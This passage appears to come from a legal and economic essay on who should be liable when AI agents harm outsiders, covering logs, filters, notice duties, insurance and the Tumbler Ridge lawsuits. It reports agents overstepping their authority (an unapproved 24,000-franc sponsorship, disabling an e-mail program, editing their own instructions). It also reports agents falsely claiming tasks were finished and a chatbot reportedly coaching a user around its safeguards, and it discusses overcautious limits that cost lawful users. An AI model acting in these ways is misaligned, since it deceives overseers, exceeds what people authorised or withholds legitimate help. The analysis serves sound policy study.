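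The week between the notice and the repetition matters under every rule based on care. The developer could have filtered the accusation or restricted the first agent within days. It probably could not have retrained the model in that time, so a court could hardly blame it for not doing so.

### Complaints from people who are not customers

The competitor first needs a complaint channel. To be useful, it must accept a forwarded e-mail from anyone, match it to an account, compare it with the agent's records and alert the company that built the agent. It must also be fast. In the case before LG München I (2026), Google took three weeks to ask the publishers for more information. At that speed, the developer would still have been collecting information when the second agent repeated the accusation.

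*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the best available survey of deployed agents' safeguards, covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It lists a bug bounty or a procedure for reporting security flaws for 18 of them. Such a procedure might catch a hacked agent, but the staff who run it may have no instructions for handling a complaint that an agent lied.

The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so a company may have safeguards it does not publicise. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. They invited the companies to correct the survey, but only four sent substantive comments. Some products will have changed since the survey. It is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what companies do internally.

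Even a good complaint channel doesn't help victims who don't know that an agent was involved. The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to their business customers, and the bicycle shop has little reason to tell people that an agent wrote its e-mails.

### Identifiers that lead to an operator

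With an identifier, the competitor would know which company to contact. The simplest kind is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or bot sends to identify itself to a website, but anyone can fake one. According to the Index, seven of the 30 agents have stable strings and published internet addresses that a website can check them against. Six others use strings like those of the Chrome browser and local or residential connections, so their traffic looks like a person's.

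A digital signature is much harder to fake. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the survey to use one. It signs each request to a website with a secret key, and the website verifies the signature with a public key that OpenAI has published. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't identify the customer behind it.

When one person acts for another, the law of agency takes account of outsiders, who need to know whom they are dealing with. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that computer scientists have neglected this problem. An identifier could work like a number plate. If a bicycle shop's agent e-mailed a competitor, the competitor would see a code in the e-mail, and the developer could match it to the shop without publishing the owner's name.

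An experiment with live agents suggests that the code would have to be verifiable. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had their own e-mail and chat accounts. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and the researchers found weaknesses that let someone impersonate an owner. If a display name were enough identification, a malicious rival could send defamatory e-mails that appeared to come from the bicycle shop's agent.

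Companies also have a commercial reason to hide their agents, because a website that recognises an agent can block it. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Identifiers may therefore remain rare unless the law or large websites require them.

### Logs and the cause of the accusation

An activity log records a user's instructions, each action an agent takes and the result. Yao wants courts to use these logs as their main evidence of where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. A log would help a court distinguish the contacts he had requested from the unrequested payment.

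The sales agent's log could show whether the shop owner asked for attacks on the competitor or the builder's standing instructions encouraged them. If neither did, the model would be the suspected cause.

A log has to record events, not just the agent's description of them. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't. One agent had no tool for deleting an e-mail, so it disabled its entire e-mail program without properly checking that the confidential information was gone. The agents could also change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, so a log is safer where the agent can't edit it. The researchers were looking for failures, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

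According to the Index, ten of the 30 agents give users a detailed record of the agent's actions, and six give only a summary of its reasoning. Twelve either have no usage monitoring or only tell users when they reach a usage limit. The developers may keep fuller records themselves. Fuller records help victims, but keeping them means storing many customers' private messages, so developers should delete logs once nobody is likely to need them.

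A log may still not show which company's work caused the accusation. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a copy of the original model and testing it separately. If the builder's version makes the accusation in 40 of 1,000 trials and the original model never does, they would consider it reasonable to blame the builder's changes.

That conclusion could be wrong for an agent, because a model may pass a standard test and disparage competitors only when it has a sales target and an e-mail account. A fairer test would change one part at a time, for instance by running a different developer's model with the same tools and instructions. If only the original model disparages competitors, the builder's instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

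### Suspension, limits and confirmation

The developer's direct customer is the builder. If the developer suspends the builder's account, it stops the bicycle shop's agent and those of all the builder's other customers. The builder could avoid this by attaching a separate code to each customer's requests, so that the developer could block only the bicycle shop.

Not all agents allow such precise control. The Index found documented ways for users to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others act autonomously without any documented stop function, and some business platforms cannot stop one of a customer's agents without stopping them all.

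Suspension makes the most sense for people who misuse agents repeatedly, although they may return under another name. The shop owner did not ask for the accusation and may not have known about it. Disabling the agent's e-mail function until the builder corrected the problem would be more proportionate, but neither measure would affect the repair shop's agent.

An output filter, which checks text before the agent sends it, could stop both agents. The competitor's name, like the plumber's, could trigger a closer check, here by a second model that looks for an accusation of fraud. Feng would limit filters to obvious infringements, because EU law requires copyright filters to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material.

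Such a limit matters because the competitor's own lawyer might use an agent built on the same model to draft a complaint, which would have to quote the accusation. A filter that checks only the words would block the victim's complaint as well.

An action filter controls what an agent does, so it can work without judging whether a statement is true. It might pause the agent after 50 nearly identical e-mails to strangers, which in this case would have prevented 4,950 of the 5,000 e-mails before anyone complained. Legitimate newsletters would need an exception, and a determined fraudster could divide the e-mails among many accounts. But a limit on bulk e-mail costs little, and a German court might well see it as an easy precaution that a company must take from the start.

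Many builders have to set up such controls themselves. The Index reports that eight of the 30 agents restrict their tools' permissions or range of actions, and nine have no documented guardrails. Platforms for building agents, such as those of Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so a small firm could release a sales agent without turning them on.

The agent could also ask the shop owner before sending anything. Checking all 5,000 e-mails at ten seconds each would take her almost 14 hours, so the agent should show her the template and any e-mail that differs from it. If she then approved an accusation she knew was false, she would be the primary wrongdoer and the developer would be at most a contributor.

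Agents rarely request approval in a case like this. In the Index, four agents require approval only for high-risk steps such as payments and logins, and three require it for sensitive operations such as changing files. Perplexity's Comet gives users no way to intervene once a task has started. HubSpot's business agents request approval by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it.

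Confirmation also depends on the person reading carefully. Yao recalls the American lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended those decisions after others questioned whether they existed. If lawyers can miss invented cases in their own brief, a busy shop owner can miss one false sentence in a sales e-mail.

### Retraining the model

Only a change to the model can correct a general tendency to smear competitors. According to Riedl and Desai, after a model's initial training, developers usually shape its behaviour by first training it on examples of good responses. A separate program then scores the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To correct the sales agent, the developer could add training tasks in which the model must win customers without making unsupported accusations.

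This would also protect companies that have never complained. But it can't guarantee that protection, and it could make the model refuse to help a consumer group warn people about a real fraud.

Riedl and Desai thought agents with harmless goals were increasingly unlikely to choose plans that openly harmed others. The reported hit piece is a counterexample, but a single case doesn't disprove the trend.

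Newer models sometimes don't repeat older models' falsehoods. Henderson and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely said one of them, Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about the subject, but version 4.0 did not. The two versions differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that a developer can remove a particular falsehood on request. In 2023 the researchers found ways to reduce the risk, but no easy or perfect technical fix.

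A developer that receives the competitor's notice should therefore filter the accusation first, and retrain the model if tests reveal a wider problem. It should repeat those tests on each new version, because a later change could bring the problem back.

### Who in the chain can act

The builder had the best chance of preventing the first 5,000 e-mails because it knew that the agent would write to strangers and could have limited bulk e-mail or required the shop owner's approval. The shop owner could have checked what the agent was doing. After the harm, she can use the list of recipients, which the developer may lack, to send all 5,000 a correction.

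Some developers can do almost all of this themselves. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent. The Index describes a split for HubSpot's agents, where the platform can't anticipate every use and the business customer can't inspect the model. Hacker and Holweg would divide testing the same way, with the developer testing the model under general conditions and the company that adapts it testing the result for its intended use.

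*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy, with more responsibility moving from users to developers at each level. The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the car isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the company responsible.

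The proposal reasonably requires less of the shop owner when she can't supervise the agent. It is less useful for deciding between the other two companies, because it groups everyone on the development side together. The level of supervision can also change from task to task. A single ChatGPT window can answer a question under close supervision and then act on websites largely by itself.

### Whether upstream developers should be exempt

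Feng would exempt developers that supply models to businesses from having to act on notices about particular infringements. The sales-agent case supports that view up to the first notice, because the builder chose the purpose, supplied the tools and could correct the agent without affecting anyone else. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that a developer should generally not be liable for risks that come only from a customer's use of the model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations.

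The repetition is harder to reconcile with an exemption. The repair shop's agent came from a different builder, which knew nothing about the first notice, so even a perfect complaint to the first builder would not have protected the competitor from the second agent. If 2,000 builders used the model, the competitor would have had to find and notify all of them, while the developer already had a connection to each one.

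A defender of the exemption could reply that the model might not be responsible for the repetition. Perhaps a recipient posted the bicycle shop's e-mail online, and the repair shop's agent found it there. This is realistic, since Shapira and colleagues observed agents passing libellous claims to one another. In that case the developer would be policing a rumour, which it has no special ability to do. The repair shop agent's log could help settle whether this happened, by showing which pages the agent had opened.

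A narrower exemption would account for both possibilities. The developer would forward a first notice to the builder and act only if the builder did not respond. If agents from different builders made the same accusation, the developer would also have to investigate whether its model was the cause. Builders would still handle most complaints, leaving the developer those that only it could resolve.

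This would also be fairer to small builders. Interface observes that companies further down the chain often bear too much of the legal burden because they have little power in contract negotiations. A full exemption would leave the firm that built the sales agent responsible for a flaw it could not see or repair.

### Models that anyone can download

If both builders had downloaded the model and run it on their own computers, the developer could not have suspended either agent, read its log or filtered its e-mails, and it might not have known that the builders existed.

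The competitor could hardly have known this in advance. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, all six agents used the same agent software, OpenClaw, but four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, and two ran on Claude Opus. A person who receives an e-mail from such an agent has no obvious way to tell which model wrote it.

Somebody else could still apply most of the safeguards. The builder can keep logs, limit bulk e-mail and ask for confirmation whichever model it uses. Many builders also rent computers to run a downloaded model or the agent that uses it. Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on a separate virtual machine from the cloud company Fly.io, which could presumably have switched one off after a complaint. Legal duties could therefore fall on whoever operates the model or the machine, but they would be much harder to enforce against someone who runs everything at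 home.

The developer's own safeguards have to be in the model before release, and a user with enough technical skill may still be able to remove them by retraining the model. Riedl and Desai add that malicious users can choose base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. These models often need powerful hardware, which stops some people but not a well-funded fraudster.

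Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should take over the legal role of its manufacturer. They would judge a modification by the computing power it used and by whether it created or increased a risk. The risk criterion is essential because someone might remove a safeguard with very little computing power. If a builder deliberately trained the sales agent to ignore its limits on accusations, it would be strange to hold the original developer responsible.

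If the builder left the model unchanged, the developer's decision to release it deserves more scrutiny. The developer could have tested the model in realistic sales tasks, checked how little retraining it took to remove the safeguards, and released the model to a limited group first. A court could reasonably expect more of this testing for a downloadable model than for one on the developer's own servers, because the developer can't correct downloaded copies later.

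## Whether such duties would make AI agents safer

A developer that knows which safeguard would have stopped the bicycle shop's agent may still decide not to pay for it. The competitor suffers the harm and isn't the developer's customer, so the developer earns little by preventing it. A legal duty can give the developer a financial reason to act, but only if neglecting the duty costs more than the safeguard.

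### Why the law recruits gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed when to hold people liable for failing to prevent a wrong they could have stopped by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor can by refusing to approve a company's false accounts. He would make these gatekeepers liable only if penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene. They must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost and prevent it even when wrongdoers look for a way around them.

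Penalties do little to deter an anonymous fraudster and nothing to deter an agent that misbehaves by itself. Most victims are not the developer's customers, so it has no business from them to lose. A developer may not be able to prevent deliberate misuse, because a fraudster whose account it closes can run an open-weight model instead. But a shop owner who never wanted her agent to defame anyone has no reason to look for a model with fewer safeguards, so duties on developers should prevent accidents more reliably than crimes.

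Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner made a similar argument about internet providers in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). They wanted providers to be liable for some of the harm that malicious code on their networks causes. People who write computer viruses are hard to find and usually can't pay for the damage, but a provider can notice suspicious traffic and disconnect an infected computer. An AI developer can similarly observe its customers' agents. If agents from twenty different builders start sending the same scam, the developer can spot a pattern that no single builder could see.

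In *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003), Assaf Hamdani warned that strict liability can drive honest customers away. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, and ten of them are fraudsters who together do $1 million of harm a year. If the developer must pay for the harm and can't identify the fraudsters, it has to charge every customer another $1,000 a year. If 500 honest customers leave, the extra charge rises to $2,000, and more honest customers leave. The fraudsters stay as long as fraud earns them more than the charge. A developer can partly avoid this problem by charging according to risk, for instance by requiring a deposit before a new customer's agent may e-mail thousands of strangers.

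### A safeguard that costs $2 million

Suppose a developer's agents do $10 million of harm to third parties each year. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would reduce this to $4 million, so it is worth having. Handling victims' notices costs the developer $500,000 a year, and this would fall in proportion if the harm fell. A fifth of the harm happens after a notice. The table shows what the developer would pay under different rules, in millions of dollars a year, excluding the cost of the safeguard.

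| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to stop | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Orders to stop, plus damages for harm after notice | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Strict liability for all harm, before notice costs | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Negligence, if courts demand the safeguard | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

If the law only orders developers to stop, a developer that adds the safeguard saves just the cost of handling 60% of the notices, or $300,000. If the developer must also pay damages for harm after notice, it saves another $1.2 million, because that harm falls from $2 million to $800,000. A developer interested only in money would still leave the safeguard out, since the total saving of $1.5 million is less than the safeguard's $2 million cost. Under strict liability, the safeguard is well worth buying.

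Negligence gives developers just as strong an incentive to install the safeguard if courts regard going without it as careless. A developer without the safeguard would owe the $6 million of harm that it would have prevented, while a developer that installed it would owe nothing and the victims would bear the remaining $4 million. But a court can require the safeguard only if somebody shows that it exists and what it would have prevented, and the developer usually has that evidence.

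Weaker duties can be enough when the safeguard is cheap. A limit on bulk e-mail might cost $100,000 a year and prevent $1 million of harm. The developer would save $50,000 on notices and $200,000 in damages for harm after notice, so it would introduce the limit. Even for the $2 million safeguard, damages for harm after notice would be a sufficient incentive if that harm made up more than about 28% of the total. That share is plausible for a tool that people use to harass the same victim repeatedly, but not for an agent that empties a bank account once.

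The first row is also based on a court ordering the developer only to stop the wrong that the victim reported. If a German court followed *Dead Island* and ordered the safeguard itself, the developer would have to install it or risk a fine for every violation. Such an order could achieve as much as damages if the judge chose the right safeguard.

Strict liability may be weaker in practice than in the table. If victims recover less than a third of their losses, the safeguard saves the developer less than $2 million, and the developer has no reason to buy it. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list never sued, and a hotel may never discover that an agent wrote the complaints about it.

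Even under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, courts consider how carefully a company does something but rarely whether it should do so much of it, a gap the economist Steven Shavell identified in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose that, after paying for the safeguard, the developer earns $3 million a year from letting agents e-mail strangers without approval, and that this feature causes all of the remaining $4 million of harm. The developer would keep the feature under negligence but drop it under strict liability, because it would then have to pay for the harm.

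Dropping the feature benefits society by $1 million if customers value it at exactly what they pay. If they value it at $2 million more than they pay, dropping it loses society $1 million. Strict liability therefore leads to better decisions about risky features only when the developer receives most of the benefit. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence is based on this condition.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

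If a duty depends on what a company knows, the company can benefit from not looking. The most serious case involves a chatbot rather than an agent. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what the company had known. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned it but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

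The victims and their families describe a more serious failure. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relies on what whistleblowers told the *Wall Street Journal*. These allegations have not been proven.

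OpenAI and Altman face 41 lawsuits in California from survivors, families, the province and the local school district. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police.

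The idea of such a duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a California case from the 1970s. A psychiatric patient told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. The state's Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect others once they recognise, or should recognise, that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). Twenty-nine American states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 permit therapists to warn.

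Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This is a good reason not to apply rules written for therapists, but a court could still create a similar duty for companies that receive the same kind of information. A bigger obstacle may be that the killer in Tarasoff had named his victim. If the shooter's chats did not indicate whom she might attack, OpenAI could have alerted the police but not the people in danger.

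Part of the dispute may concern what ChatGPT told the shooter rather than a duty to warn. *Mother Jones* has reported that the chatbot advised her on how to get around its own safeguards and improve an ammunition device. OpenAI would then have to defend those answers as well as its decision not to call the police. The public may soon be able to judge some of this. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a judge ordered the release of most of the conversations on 3 December but kept those about weapons and explosives sealed for now.

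### The incentive not to know

Lior calls the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because software flagged the account and people then reviewed it. A competitor that never looked for threats would have been harder to blame, even though its users would have been more dangerous. Lior recognises that a broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that chatbots have evidently contributed to serious harm.

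Courts may find this difficult, because wilful blindness concerns a specific fact, whereas every large developer knows only in general that some of its users are violent. A rule based on what a company *should* have known would work better. It would also cover companies that monitor their users but ignore the results. Lior cites a lawsuit against Google over the suicide of a man who had become attached to its chatbot Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but nobody restricted it.

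American law has penalised online services before for monitoring their content. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe over a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed. In 1995 another court treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards, although it had missed the post in question. Congress passed Section 230 partly to overturn the Prodigy ruling. The law removed the penalty for monitoring, but the courts interpreted it so broadly that it also protected services that did not monitor their content at all.

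A narrower rule could stop claimants from using the mere existence of a monitoring programme against a developer, but let them use a warning that its staff had read and dismissed. American aviation has a comparable arrangement. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can normally avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

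Protection of this kind only removes a reason not to look for dangers, and monitoring still costs money. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) explains that strict liability gives a company a reason to look, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes gains from discovering a danger early. Under negligence, it gains only if courts treat a failure to investigate as careless. A developer subject to contributor duties gains even less, because what it discovers may trigger a duty it didn't have before.

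Liability can also discourage a company from sharing what it already knows. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's government could not get the shooter's conversations from OpenAI before suing. OpenAI has also gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have been concerned about privacy, but a company facing dozens of lawsuits also has an interest in withholding such records.

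Agents make the question more pressing because their logs record actions. Many people write about violence without intending it, but if a user writes about an attack and then has an agent order gun parts and look up when a school opens, the developer has much stronger evidence of intent. A developer that deleted these logs immediately would protect its customers' privacy and also avoid learning about such plans.

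### Costs for innocent users

A company that can be liable for not calling the police will call them more often. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so even a very accurate system would report many harmless people. Suppose 100 users out of 300 million are planning a killing. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would report about 30,000 innocent people, or more than 300 for each real threat it catches. Human reviewers can reduce this number, but Lior notes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence.

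Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states as they adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* duty, and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate seems high for a rule that directly affects only people in therapy, so other differences between the states may explain part of it. But chatbot users can also hide violent thoughts, and they can switch to an unmonitored open-weight model more easily than a patient can find another therapist.

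Other safeguards affect users who have done nothing suspicious. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even when the information is available elsewhere online. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A historian or someone planning a school's security will therefore get worse answers too. So will teenagers with an innocent interest in weapons, because OpenAI also plans to withhold practical details from under-18s who show no sign of violent intent.

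The developer bears only a small part of these costs. In the numerical example, suppose the safeguard also blocks lawful tasks worth $5 million to users but costs the developer only $500,000 in lost sales. The safeguard would then cost society $7 million but prevent only $6 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would install it anyway, because it would avoid $6 million in liability at a cost of $2.5 million. A court deciding a negligence case could count the users' losses and conclude that a careful developer would leave the safeguard out.

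This is the best economic argument for negligence over strict liability, and it applies to notice duties too. Germany's locked Wi-Fi networks and the mistaken takedown requests sent to Google both show how lawful users can lose when a company can avoid liability by restricting what they can do. Competition limits the damage if users can switch to a developer with better-designed safeguards, but it helps less when every developer faces the same liability and reacts the same way.

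### Companies that cannot pay

Liability loses much of its effect on a company that can't pay. Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it because their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million.

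Law360 also reported that the company planned to auction its assets, starting with a $20 million bid from Disney. Its creditors won't be repaid in full unless it raises at least $50 million. Anyone with an unpaid injury claim would normally have to share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid.

Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The case is therefore weak evidence that liability ruins AI companies, but it shows that a claim may be worth little against a company that has run out of money.

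Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why a developer's inability to pay for all the harm it causes affects safety as well as compensation. This problem can arise for a small company as well as for a large developer facing a catastrophe. Suppose a start-up worth $3 million has a 1% chance each year that its agents will do $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only the $3 million it has, so its own expected loss is $30,000. It would therefore refuse to spend $50,000 a year to remove the danger completely.

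Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the start-up needed $100 million of cover, an insurer would charge at least $1 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk should reduce the premium by about $500,000, so even a poor company would have a reason to install it. The insurer could also refuse to cover agents without activity logs or limits on bulk e-mail. Victims would benefit too, because the insurer could pay them.

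However, insurers have little data to calculate a fair premium for a new kind of agent, and some would rather not cover the risk at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell at a reasonable price, it would in effect ban small developers and builders. A legislature could require modest cover at first and raise the amount as insurers gained experience.

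Insurance can also make people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory or introduced no-fault rules that limited drivers' liability. They found in a 2003 working paper that more insurance led to more traffic deaths, and that the no-fault rules increased deaths by about 6%. An AI insurer might avoid some of this problem because, while a car insurer can't watch every driver, an AI insurer can test an agent before covering it and inspect the logs afterwards.

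American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents that would bankrupt one of them. Each must insure every site it runs for about $500 million. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor to a pool that can exceed $16 billion. They therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety. A similar pool for AI developers could compensate the victims of a large cyberattack, but it would cover only a fraction of the $5 trillion disaster considered earlier.

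Notices don't help against a one-time catastrophe. If a single incident caused all the harm in the numerical example, none of it would come after a notice, and the developer would save nothing by preparing for a notice. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules imposed in advance work better when companies can't pay for the harm or may escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies understand the risk better than regulators do. Developers of powerful agents fit both descriptions, which is a good reason to combine liability with the pre-release checks Ramakrishnan recommends.

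### What happened when other industries' liability changed

Researchers have not yet measured whether liability reduces accidents with AI agents. Medicine provides the best evidence on liability in general, because American states changed their rules at different times. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied records of millions of births from 1989 to 2001 and found that doctors performed more procedures and mothers had more complications where states capped damages for pain and suffering. This suggests that the threat of paying damages had made doctors more careful.

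Complications fell, however, where states restricted a rule that let victims collect the full amount from any one defendant. Currie and MacLeod attribute this to doctors becoming more careful once they, rather than a wealthy hospital, had to pay for their own mistakes. The finding is a reason not to always make the richest company pay. If victims of the sales agent could collect everything from the developer, the firm that built the agent would have less reason to limit the agent's e-mails, unless its contract required it to reimburse the developer.

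Liability can also lead people to take precautions that achieve nothing. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty can't sue for negligent treatment but their family members can. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5% with no measurable harm to patients. The study might have missed a small harm, but doctors were probably ordering some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves. Developers might similarly add warnings and approval requests that users click through without reading.

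In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that state laws restricting liability between 1981 and 2000 led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting traffic accidents. They argued that this happened because lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper. The states that passed these laws may have differed from others in other ways, and not every restriction had the same effect. Still, liability could similarly reduce safety if it made developers withhold agents that find security flaws.

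Medical implants offer a closer parallel to the AI supply chain. In the early 1990s, lawsuits over jaw implants drew in DuPont, which had supplied a cheap material for them. Large suppliers of such materials then stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants, measured by patents, fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. The suppliers' innovation did not fall noticeably, because implants were a tiny part of their business. A laboratory might similarly stop selling its model to builders of medical or financial agents if those customers brought in little revenue and a lot of liability.

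A German law on social networks offers more direct evidence about notice duties. From 2018 it required large networks to remove reported illegal posts quickly, with fines of up to €50 million for failing to handle complaints properly. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared places with different levels of far-right social media use. After the law took effect, hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for every standard deviation of additional use. The effect is small, and the law covered posts that many people could see and report, unlike private conversations with an agent.

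### Changes after lawsuits against AI companies

AI companies have changed their products soon after lawsuits. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls, and it introduced them in late September. In October 2024 Character.AI faced its first lawsuit over a teenager's death. It then added protections for teenagers in stages, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

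No court had ordered these changes or awarded damages, though the companies may well have feared that one would. They were also under pressure from bad publicity and regulators' questions. The reported change to Grok in Minnesota is better evidence that law can change a model.

The timing of OpenAI's response to Tumbler Ridge suggests that political pressure mattered too. O'Leary's letter came 16 days after the shooting and two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. In it, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and further work on the criteria for reporting threats. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. But OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, so the shooting can't explain the whole change.

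It is also unclear how far the new criteria apply to old cases. Canada's AI minister announced that OpenAI would review accounts it had flagged earlier and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number could reflect better detection, a lower threshold or more dangerous users. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). That report would be useful evidence only if it included how many of the people OpenAI reported turned out to be dangerous and how many attackers OpenAI missed.
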